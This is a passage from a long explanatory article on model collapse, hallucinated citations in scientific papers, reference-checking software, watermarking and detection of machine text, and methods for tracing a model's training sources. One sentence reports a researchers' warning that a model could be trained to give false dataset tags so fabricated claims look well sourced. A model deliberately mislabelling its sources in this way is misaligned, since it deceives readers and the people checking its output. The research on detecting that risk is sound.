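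Le also repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, the small language model that Shumailov and colleagues had used. Over ten generations without new human text, its perplexity rose from 47 to 102, and 59 per cent of rare words remained. If words had been lost only by chance, 33 per cent would have remained. Le thinks more remained because each generation started from OPT's original weights, which already contained many of the words.

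### Keeping the original data

Companies can keep human text when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each successive model's output to it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises their finding that this prevents model collapse.

A simple calculation shows why the approach helps. If new text replaces the old, random changes in an item's share build up with every generation. If it is added to the old text, each new batch is a smaller part of the total and changes the share less. For a common item, with batches of equal size and models that reproduce frequencies without bias, the variance of its share after t generations is approximately

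- with replacement: t × p(1 − p)/N
- with accumulation: (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/(t + 1)²) × p(1 − p)/N

The sum in the second line never exceeds 0.65, so any number of generations with accumulation causes less random change than a single generation with replacement.

Le's results agree. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.3 when Le kept all the earlier text, compared with 7.7 when Le replaced it. This is better evidence than the figure of 100 per cent for rare words, which is true by definition because the original text never leaves the collection.

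This remedy preserves rare information, but it also preserves old errors, such as phantom references in the original text. A company also cannot assume that newly published human text is independent of models, since people may write down what a chatbot told them.

Le explores this with a mathematical model of people who can either ask an AI system or find an answer themselves at a cost c. If a correct answer is worth 1, those who find it themselves gain 1 − c, and those who ask gain a on average, where a is the AI's accuracy. People switch to the better option until the two are equal, which gives

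a = 1 − c

The AI's accuracy settles at 70 per cent if it costs people 0.3 to check its answers and find out when it is wrong, and would settle at 93 per cent if the cost were 0.05. Le has not tested this with real people.

### The dispute over what collapse means

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is partly because they use the word "collapse" differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in performance as models train on more synthetic data over time. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), "total collapse" means a model ends up producing a single token. *Context Collapse* describes "strong model collapse", in which synthetic data can stop a model from improving even when it makes up as little as 0.1 per cent of the training data.

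*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that a 2025 position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight definitions of model collapse. The position paper's title calls the multiple definitions and unrealistic assumptions a distraction from "real world threats". *Context Collapse* reports a similar objection, that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* calls training entirely on the last model's output a worst case unlikely in practice.

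Even that worst case can take a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows mathematically that models of simple distributions forget slowly when they learn from many samples. This is consistent with the claim that 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop progress, because a model can stop improving without losing what it already has. For attributions, the most relevant danger is the gradual loss of rare details rather than nonsensical output.

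### Fluent text with missing facts

A model trained on machine-written text may stay fluent while its facts become less accurate. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic training data, cites evidence that this happens in language models. Random loss of information should affect rarely mentioned details, such as a paper's co-authors, before it affects grammar and common words.

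Le found a similar pattern when training OPT-125m on scientific abstracts, with 30 per cent new human text in each generation. The model became worse at predicting both rare and common words, but its performance fell more than twice as much on rare ones. Models do not always stay fluent, though. After 12 generations, one of Le's simpler models produced "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

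Le directly tested how well models retain facts by inventing 2,000 people and assigning each to a city. The training text mentioned 200 of them hundreds of times, 800 a few times and 1,000 about once. When 30 per cent of the text in each generation was new, later models named the correct city for 19 per cent of people, compared with 55 per cent when all the text was new. Recall barely declined for the people mentioned most often.

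Those models all started from OPT's original weights. When each generation instead continued from the previous one's weights, accuracy rose to 65 per cent, because the models could add new facts to those they had already learned. But when 40 per cent of people moved between generations, these models named a former city for 21 per cent of people, compared with 8 per cent for models that started from the original weights. A false reference might persist in the same way after it is corrected, although Le tested changing facts, not corrected errors.

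Text can become more regular before it deteriorates. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations and found that rarer language patterns disappeared first. They also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A reader who judged early generations by how orderly the text looked could therefore miss the loss of rarer patterns.

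### Rewriting without retraining

Text can also change as it passes from one model to another, even if nobody trains either model on it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated texts into other languages and back into English, and the researchers compared each new English version with the original. Distortion built up over the chain and often grew when they added more languages or models. Stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

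*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length as models passed texts along a chain. Different texts tended to move towards particular levels of these properties, and this tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had people read either original texts or versions that AI had rewritten 100 times in succession. It warns that readers may not notice what the rewriting filters out, and may even prefer the result.

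Small losses can add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of keeping a claim's source, only about 37 per cent of sources would survive 100 rewrites (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The 99 per cent figure is hypothetical, but researchers could measure the real rate by checking after each rewrite whether every claim still had its original source. They could also count how many qualifications such as "may" disappear.

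### Would famous names gain credit?

Suppose the fictitious night-shift researcher Lena Ortmann is little known, while Tomas Reikl is a famous sleep researcher. If repeated training loses rare items first, Ortmann's name should tend to disappear before Reikl's, and Reikl might then get credit for her finding. Neither Le nor Guo, Wu and Yiu tested this hypothesis.

Chance losses alone leave each name's expected share of credit unchanged, because the rare names that survive gain, on average, what the others lose. Little-known researchers as a group would keep the same expected share, but fewer of them would receive any credit. Credit would shift towards famous people on average only if something else favoured them.

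A model that has forgotten a name may substitute a common one. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references already tend to name prominent researchers. Companies may also train on the text to which earlier models assigned the highest probability. When Le kept only the most likely half of OPT-125m's output in each generation, 5 per cent of rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half.

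Le's equation for facts that do not change gives a rough idea of how much credit could move. The long-run share of correct attributions would be

q = φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ)

Here φ is the chance that new human text supplies the correct attribution, and σ is the chance that a model passes on a correct attribution from the previous generation. With made-up values of φ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8, q is about 0.68. If models credited half of the remaining 32 per cent of findings to famous people, about 16 per cent of all findings would be falsely credited to them.

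Researchers could test the hypothesis by replacing Le's people and cities with findings and authors. They would choose some authors at random, make them famous by mentioning them often in unrelated text, and record the names each generation of models gave in its wrong answers. If the chosen authors' share of the wrong answers grew from one generation to the next, but not in a comparison where every author appeared equally often, repeated training would be moving credit towards famous names.

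## Checking references before and after publication

Removing a false reference before publication keeps it from reaching other authors, search tools and training data. Copied errors also become less common when authors look up the original, as the misprint model showed. Software can now do much of this checking, but when it fails to find a real work, it often reports that the work doesn't exist.

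### How a checker reaches a verdict

CiteTracer, the checker described in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), splits each reference into fields such as title and authors and gathers matching records from databases and the web. It then compares the fields one by one and passes doubtful cases to language models for a verdict.

Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, documents a free program of that name that follows a similar sequence. A language model extracts the details from the bibliography, and the program looks for each reference in five indexes, including Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref. It flags a reference for closer inspection if

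- no index lists it,
- it names at least three authors and fewer than 60 per cent of them match a known paper,
- its DOI or arXiv identifier leads to a different paper, or
- its web address is broken or leads to something else.

A language model then searches the web for the exact title, authors and venue of each flagged reference, and rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely.

In the earlier example of the fictitious researcher Lena Ortmann, the program would not find "Nocturnal Work and Memory Loss" in any index, because nobody wrote it, and would then search the web for it. If a reference gave the wrong journal and year for her real paper, the program would only issue a warning. It would accept a sentence crediting her with discovering that night shifts cause dementia, because it does not compare claims with sources.

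Errors in extracting references can invalidate a check for fabricated ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) retracts the phantom rate of 17.0 per cent from İlter's first audit of 50 survey papers. When İlter read the references from the authors' source files instead of PDFs, 13 of 9,012 were fabricated, or 0.14 per cent. None of the supposed phantoms that İlter could trace to a source file was a fabrication. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no references.

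Some of the fabrications would also deceive a checker that reads the text correctly. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct arXiv identifier but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. The identifier leads to a real paper, which seems to confirm the reference. Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed real and invented details in this way, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of them.

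### An audit at four cents a paper

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran RefChecker on accepted papers from three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and from USENIX Security. They counted only nonexistent works and references with substantially wrong author lists. In 2025, about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers contained at least two likely hallucinated references. A few bibliographies had five or more, and some award-winning papers were affected.

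One of the scans cost about four cents a paper. At that price, checking all 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost about $190.

The result is much higher than GPTZero's, whose staff confirmed false references in 1.1 per cent of the same year's NeurIPS papers. RefChecker may have found more, but false alarms could also explain part of the gap. Suppose a paper has 50 references, all real, and the software wrongly condemns each one with probability f. The chance of at least two false alarms is

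1 − (1 − f)^50 − 50f(1 − f)^49

If the false-alarm rate f is 0.7 per cent, the chance is 4.8 per cent, or about one paper in 21. A false-alarm rate below 1 per cent could therefore explain the whole result, so the finding depends on how reliably the web search confirms that real references exist.

Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four other checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged the fewest good references, 20, but missed 15 of the problematic ones.

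RefChecker must have raised false alarms far less often in the conference audit than in Badalova and Mayr's test, because the audit usually classed fewer than 1 per cent of references as hallucinated. Badalova and Mayr also counted problems such as wrong venues, which the audit ignored. Their test is a better guide to what an author would see when running the program on a draft.

### Why rare fabrications are hard to find

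Even a modest false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when nearly all references are real. If a checker catches a share d of false references and flags a share f of real ones, and a share p of all references are false, the number of false alarms for each correct detection is

f(1 − p)/(dp)

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured d and f for a range of checkers, using real references and 14 kinds of false ones. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to these results, assuming 1 per cent of references are false.

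| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 76 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 4 |

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Most models were also too likely to flag references to papers published after their training data ended.

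The best results came from running bibtex-updater, a rule-based program, on every reference and asking a model only about the uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues developed this program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper bound. The checkers' ranking depends on whether a real work with wrong details counts as a hallucination, and conferences have not agreed on that.

ICLR 2026 used an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references, but its organisers reported that the checker had a significant rate of false positives. The scan takes little effort, and most of the work is people reviewing what it flags.

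### Letting the model write only an identifier

Developers can prevent most invented references by not letting the model write them. Tay describes a design with four steps:

1. The database gives each passage an identifier, which stays with the passage when a search retrieves it.
2. The model writes only the identifier after a claim, as in "Nurses recall fewer words after night shifts [R1]."
3. Ordinary code checks that every identifier belongs to a passage that the search retrieved.
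4. Code replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

The model never writes an author's name or a page number, so it can't get one wrong. If it makes up an identifier, such as R9 when the search retrieved only five passages, the answer fails the third step and the system can ask the model to try again. This works well for academic search tools because they draw on a fixed collection of records, but a chatbot that searches the open web can't easily do the same.

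Tay tested two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, by running 50 references from each through a checking service. Of the 100 references, 93 matched a known work, although 14 of these had minor errors, mostly in the year or journal name. The service flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay traced all of them to real works. Some had no DOI, some had the wrong first author, and one tool had shortened the title "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen".

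Tay attributes most of these errors to the indexes, which sometimes merge different versions of a paper or misread its details. Code that copies a faulty record accurately will reproduce its errors. The sample is also too small to rule out the occasional invented reference. If 3 per cent of the tools' references were invented, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time.

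### When the database already lists the phantom

Checking a reference against an index assumes that the index lists only real works. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 papers on artificial intelligence in education and related fields, published from 2023 to 2025. They found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. An author who searches Google Scholar for such a reference may find an entry that exists only because other papers cite it. The check is then circular, because every citation behind the entry may go back to the same mistake.

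Tay observes that Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex do not seem to create entries for references they can't match. RefChecker uses both, so its first stage has some protection against phantom references. But its second stage searches the web, and a web search led ChatGPT to accept the nonexistent article credited to Ben Williamson. A phantom that fails the first stage could therefore pass the second if the model treats a page citing the work as evidence that the work exists.

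A stricter checker would accept only evidence from the work itself, such as the publisher's page or the journal issue's contents list. This would catch more phantom references, but it would also wrongly flag more old books and other real works that appear online only in citations.

A phantom reference can also affect an index without getting its own entry. Tay warns that if the matching rules are too loose, software may link a garbled reference to a real paper with a similar title, which adds a false citation to that paper's count. Identifier-based tools have a related weakness, because they would pass on any fake paper that got into their index.

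### Comparing the claim with the source

A reference can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 30 per cent of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the figure is out of date. The 2026 paper also cites research showing that whether a model attaches a citation is separable from whether its statement came from the cited passage.

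*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares claims with their sources. The tool finds the source paragraphs most similar to the citing sentence, and a small model judges whether they imply or contradict it. If the small model isn't confident, a larger one answers the same question several times and the tool uses the majority answer. If fewer than 60 per cent of the larger model's answers agree, the tool marks the result as undecided.

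Li and colleagues tested it on 6,350 miscitations that a model had written and experts had checked. With the full text of the source, it scored between 80 and 100 per cent, depending on the underlying model. The same models scored between 55 and 97 per cent when given the whole paper in one prompt.

These scores are generous, because the tool had three attempts at each case and needed only one correct verdict with a correct explanation. If attempts succeed independently with probability s, the score is

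1 − (1 − s)³

A tool that succeeds on 42 per cent of single attempts would therefore score 80 per cent. Every case was also a miscitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the tool would wrongly flag a correct citation. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its test of a reference checker, which used only false references.

When the source is behind a paywall, BibAgent relies on statements about it in other papers. It groups these statements and weights each group by the influence of the papers they come from. A group counts as +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The tool accepts the citation if the weighted total is above 0.3 and rejects it if it is below −0.3. It scored between 54 and 80 per cent on the simpler miscitations, compared with 2 to 36 per cent for models that searched the web.

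This is circular, much as finding a phantom in Google Scholar is. Fewer than 20 per cent of the publications citing the 1980 letter about opioids described it as a study of hospital patients. Suppose nobody could read the letter, and an author cited it as showing that opioids are safe in general. If groups with 80 per cent of the weight supported that claim and the rest contradicted it, the total would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the tool would accept the miscitation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce shared misconceptions and favour prestigious papers.

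*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect unsupported citations from a model's internal activity while it writes. It measures how much the model draws on the supplied documents, how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes the hidden state, and whether the two push in the same direction. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the best detector caught 69 per cent of unsupported citations, but only 33 per cent of its alarms were correct. About 19 per cent of the citations in the data were unsupported, so the detector did better than chance, but readers would still get about two false alarms for every correct one.

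Correct citations tended to show stronger use of stored knowledge than incorrect ones, which counts against the view that models miscite because they rely too much on memory. But the data included only 107 unsupported citations from the larger model, and the labels came from another model. The method also needs access to the model's weights while it writes, so a journal can't use it on a submitted manuscript.

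In their introduction, Dassen and colleagues deliberately miscited Shakespeare's sonnets as support for the claim that citations increase readers' trust, and they revealed this at the end.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, gave eight recent models 1,453 citations to check, each with the relevant passage from the source. The models had the most trouble with errors that depend on meaning, such as turning a finding about Twitter into a claim about all social media. Extended reasoning helped them name the type of error but made little difference to whether they recognised that a citation was wrong. Two researchers who labelled the same samples didn't always agree on the type either. Their agreement scores were 0.63 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

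These tools could help an editor decide which citations to read first, but they are not accurate enough to replace reading the source.

### Few corrections after publication

Most invented references survive peer review, and publishers seldom correct them later. Retraction Watch reports that by February 2026 publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on more than 98 per cent of the 2,810 biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit. Many of the papers were recent, and their publishers may not have known about the invented references before the audit.

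Readers don't always report suspicious references. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 44.4 per cent of researchers chose a response that amounted to doing nothing when they came across one.

Some publishers act in severe cases. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns submissions with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects a submission if more than a small proportion of its references are doubtful. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

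### Banning authors and retracting papers

In 2026 arXiv announced that authors who submit a manuscript with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output can lose the right to post there for a year. Such evidence includes hallucinated references, stray chatbot comments and leftover placeholder data. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's work only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it first. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy on social media and explained it in an interview with *Nature*. Tay notes that the announcement did not appear on a formal arXiv page.

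The high standard of proof matters because checkers often flag real works. A ban based on software alone would punish many authors whose references are real but obscure or badly formatted.

Editors and researchers disagree about what should happen to papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors accept responsibility for the whole paper when they put their names on it. Bauchner and Rivara also expect retractions to make other authors check their references more carefully.

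David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision to retract a paper should depend on how much the false reference supports its results. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, would similarly retract a paper if the false references are central to its conclusions, but considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. Most of the affected papers had only one or two false references, and Topaz believes many were honest mistakes.

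The disagreement is partly about whether a false reference is a sign that the authors were careless throughout, which would give readers reason to doubt the results as well. İlter's new audit gives this limited support, because 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, and one of these also had the most faulty identifiers of all 50 papers. But this is only evidence of carelessness with references, and it doesn't show that the authors were careless with their data.

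A correction may do more than a retraction to stop a false reference from spreading. Journals usually leave a retracted article online with a notice, so people and crawlers can still read and copy its reference list. A correction can delete the false reference from the journal's own copy, though not from copies elsewhere. Topaz and his colleagues also want indexes to attach a warning to each reference known to be false.

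## Recording and tracing the sources of training data

AI companies choose the text their models learn from, so they could keep some false references out before training begins. They would need to know the text's provenance, but people use that word for the answers to several different questions. In an invented example, a model writes "Ortmann showed in 2015 that night shifts cause dementia", but Lena Ortmann's study only tested how well nurses recalled a list of words.

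| Question | Methods that address it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did a machine write the page that makes the claim? | Watermarks and detectors | No, a health journalist wrote it |
| Which documents taught the model the claim? | Document identifiers and searches of the training data | The journalist's page |
| Does the named source support the claim? | Comparing the claim with the source | No, Ortmann tested word recall |

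All three answers can be correct at once, but only the comparison with the source exposes the error.

### How a statistical watermark works

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. *WASA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that gently restricts which words a model chooses and later uses a statistical test to find the pattern. Before each new token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens to test for the watermark.

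If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in a human text should be green by chance. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the test score is

z = (G − T/2)/√(T/4)

A text with 140 green tokens out of 200 scores 5.7. Fewer than one human-written text in ten million would score that high by chance.

Paraphrasing weakens the pattern. If only half the tokens still carry it after a rewrite, the expected count falls from 140 to 120 and the score falls to 2.8. About one human text in 350 would score that high by chance, which is far too many false alarms for a company filtering billions of pages. Lu and colleagues note that translation can also remove a watermark. But someone who rewrites a chatbot's paragraph usually leaves the author, title and year of a reference alone, so the phantom reference can remain after the evidence of machine writing is gone.

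A watermark also appears only if whoever runs the model adds it. People who run a publicly available model on their own computers can leave it out, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

### Filtering training data with a detector

Detectors look for unintentional signs of machine writing. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether a detector could protect a model that trains on an unlabelled mixture of human and machine text. They trained their detector on writing from ten subject areas and 27 models. It was 94.8 per cent accurate on similar text, but 86.1 per cent accurate on a test with four new subject areas and text from GPT-4, which was not among the 27 models.

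The researchers did not simply delete the suspicious documents. They drew a new training set at random, giving document i the weight

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ / sum of (1 − qⱼ)ᵇ over all documents

Here q is the detector's estimated probability that a machine wrote the document. The exponent b, which is at least 1, offsets the detector's tendency to label too much text as machine-written. With b = 1, a document with q = 0.1 is nine times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.9.

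They then repeatedly fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and earlier models' output. When half the mixture was human-written, the final models' perplexity was 1.5 to 25.7 per cent lower with weighted sampling than with training on all the text. Weighted sampling also did better than training on the human text alone, so a company that removed every machine-written page might lose useful training data.

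The experiment measured how well models predicted text and how varied and readable their output was, not whether they stated facts or sources correctly. Selecting training data with a perfect AI-text detector would still favour a human-written paper that cites the nonexistent Van der Geer article over a chatbot's accurate summary of a real paper.

*SynthSentry* scores a whole collection of text instead of single documents. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text known to be clean:

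s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is their average in clean text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. Using Σ prevents the score from counting the same oddity twice when two measurements tend to change together.

Each comparison used only 12 human and 12 machine-written documents. When the three scoring models were unrelated to the model that wrote the text, the chance of ranking a machine-written document above a human one was between 0.82 and 0.96. In another test, on collections with known amounts of repetitive filler, vocabulary alone correlated more closely with the amount of filler (0.97) than the combined score did (0.93). The filler was crude, however, and fluent machine text may be harder to detect by its vocabulary.

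A simple threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of clean text flagged 21 per cent of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample brought the rate to between 4 and 7 per cent in every subject area.

*SynthSentry* also shows how filtering can remove the information it is meant to protect. The researchers hid eight made-up facts in a contaminated collection, removed the highest-scoring pieces and fine-tuned a model on the rest. The model learned the facts well even without filtering, so filtering could improve its recall only slightly. When the researchers removed three-quarters of the collection, they deleted two of the eight facts in one test and three in another, and the model's recall fell. A company that filters aggressively could lose rare but correct attributions in the same way.

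### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, changed the training so that a model could learn which document each fact came from:

1. They generated 100,000 documents with facts about made-up people, such as where each person had studied. Each fact belonged to only one document.
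2. They gave every document an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They included extra copies with the sentences in a different order.
4. They fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents. Each sample answer ended with the identifier of the document that contained it.
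5. They asked about the other half and let the model write only identifiers that existed.

The model produces the answer first and then the identifier, so the probability of the two together is

P(answer, identifier | question) = P(answer | question) × P(identifier | question, answer)

The identifier is therefore another prediction, not a log of what the model used to produce the answer.

The best-performing version repeated the identifier after every sentence. The model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers, or about 42 per cent of all questions. Placing the identifier only at the start or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. But repeating it increased the training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at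 predicting ordinary prose. A version that needed less compute put the identifier once at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, which also worked reasonably well.

Khalifa and colleagues checked whether the model was just guessing identifiers from the surname in the question. They paired questions about people with the same surname and compared the ten most likely identifiers for each question. The average overlap was only 0.08, where 1 means identical lists. When the identifiers were random numbers, the model still named the right document for 39.8 per cent of its correct answers.

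Restricting the model to existing identifiers prevents it from citing documents that do not exist, but not from making false attributions. More than half of the correct answers cited a real document that did not contain the fact.

The made-up documents were also much simpler than real ones, since they stated every fact in a fixed sentence pattern. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real text, with document titles as identifiers. Just adding the title after each passage worked badly, so they developed *Active Indexing*, which adds practice questions about the contents of a named document and exercises that combine several documents and cite each one. This extra material was about seven times as long as the original text.

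The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct. The first two rows are for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

| Method | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | arXiv papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title after each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Active Indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 without this training | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | No result |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the arXiv papers, but none of its citations was correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Qwen model could write only titles from the collection and GPT-4.1 had no such list. Even so, GPT-4.1 could clearly state findings without being able to name the papers. Wikipedia titles are easier to guess because they usually name the subject of the question.

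Active Indexing worked far better than adding titles alone, but about two-thirds or more of its citations were wrong. In a separate test, citation accuracy was still rising when the researchers stopped adding practice material, so 7-billion-weight models may not have reached their limit.

### Naming a dataset or a provider

A model can identify its sources more reliably when there are fewer to choose from. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets a tag and trained models to add the tag of the dataset behind an answer whenever a special marker appeared at the start of the prompt. Llama-3-8B gave the correct tag 95.9 per cent of the time and Qwen-3-8B 95.7 per cent. A separate classifier applied to the finished answers was slightly more accurate, at 98.0 and 98.6 per cent, but it required running an additional model.

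The tags did not depend only on the wording of the answers. When the researchers made some questions multiple choice and allowed only a single letter as an answer, the models were still good at naming the dataset. Methods that compared the answer with the training text did much worse, because a single letter contains almost nothing to compare.

A developer can also use a tag to make the model refuse questions that draw on a particular dataset. That would help if an entire dataset turned out to be unreliable, but phantom references are scattered through journals that are mostly sound. Adding the tags to a finished model also requires further training. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to give false tags, which would make fabricated claims look well sourced.

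*WASA* uses watermarks to identify who provided the training text. Its software inserts ten invisible characters, drawn from a set of six, into some of each provider's sentences, which allows 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different watermarks. The trained model then writes the matching watermark into its own output. In one test with ten research fields as the providers, a Llama 2 model produced the right field's watermark 77.4 per cent of the time. With 100 providers, accuracy fell to 49.9 per cent.

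Deleting the invisible characters does not defeat this system, because the operator can feed the text back to the model and have it generate the mark again. For a GPT-2 model, accuracy was 71.6 per cent after deletion, and 69.2 per cent when attackers had also replaced a fifth of the words with synonyms. But the system cannot identify a provider whose text was unmarked during training.

### Searching the training data after the fact

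Researchers can also search a model's training data without changing the model, if they have the data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool for the OLMo models, whose complete training data are public. It finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the data, which contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up a phrase, the software jumps to the right part of the index, as a person would with a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance rating of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, but there is no accuracy figure because nobody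 knows which documents produced each answer.

Such a tool can help show whether a model invented a title or copied it from its training data. If a model writes the title of a nonexistent work without searching the web, and that title appears nowhere in its complete training data, the model did not copy it from there. A match is weaker evidence of where the title came from. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and should not be treated as support for it.

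Exact matching also works less well when text has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in computer code broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. Changing the year or journal in a reference could cause a similar problem, although the title might still match.

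The documents that state a fact may not be the ones that influenced the model most. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, studied this with a model of 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages in its training data. Their method, TrackStar, calculates how each passage would change the model's weights and compares this with the change that would make a given answer more likely. With g for each of these changes, after several corrections, the score is

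score = (g_passage · g_answer)/(|g_passage| × |g_answer|)

A score near 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, so training on the passage should make the answer more likely.

For 84.5 per cent of the facts, an ordinary keyword search put at least one passage that stated the fact among its top ten results, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the passages each method had found, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than 2.5 times as much.

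For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died. The passage that TrackStar ranked highest was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and defaulted to its capital. Even if that passage influenced the answer, it would be a poor source to cite for it.

Chang and colleagues also examined 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. For 28.5 per cent of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as a name. This suggests that the model was usually guessing from fragments rather than repeating a false statement. Invented references seem to arise from the same kind of guessing. But TrackStar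 misses many passages that state a fact, so more of the errors may have come from the training text than these results show.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether software can tell a document that supports an answer from one that only resembles it. They trained nine models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles and variants of them. Some variants, called *anti-documents*, kept an article's topic, names and style but removed or changed the facts needed to answer questions about it. An anti-document for Ortmann's paper might describe her, the nurses and the word list but leave out the result.

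The researchers then trained a ranking system to prefer the supporting articles to the anti-documents. When tested on articles it had not trained on, the system ranked a correct source in its top ten 52.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for the best existing search method in each test. Its success rate was 77.2 per cent for plain questions and 17.7 per cent for indirect ones. Li and colleagues treat a high ranking as evidence that a document supports the answer, not as proof that the document caused it. The system searched a few thousand articles, whereas a commercial model learns from billions of pages.

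### A true record of a false attribution

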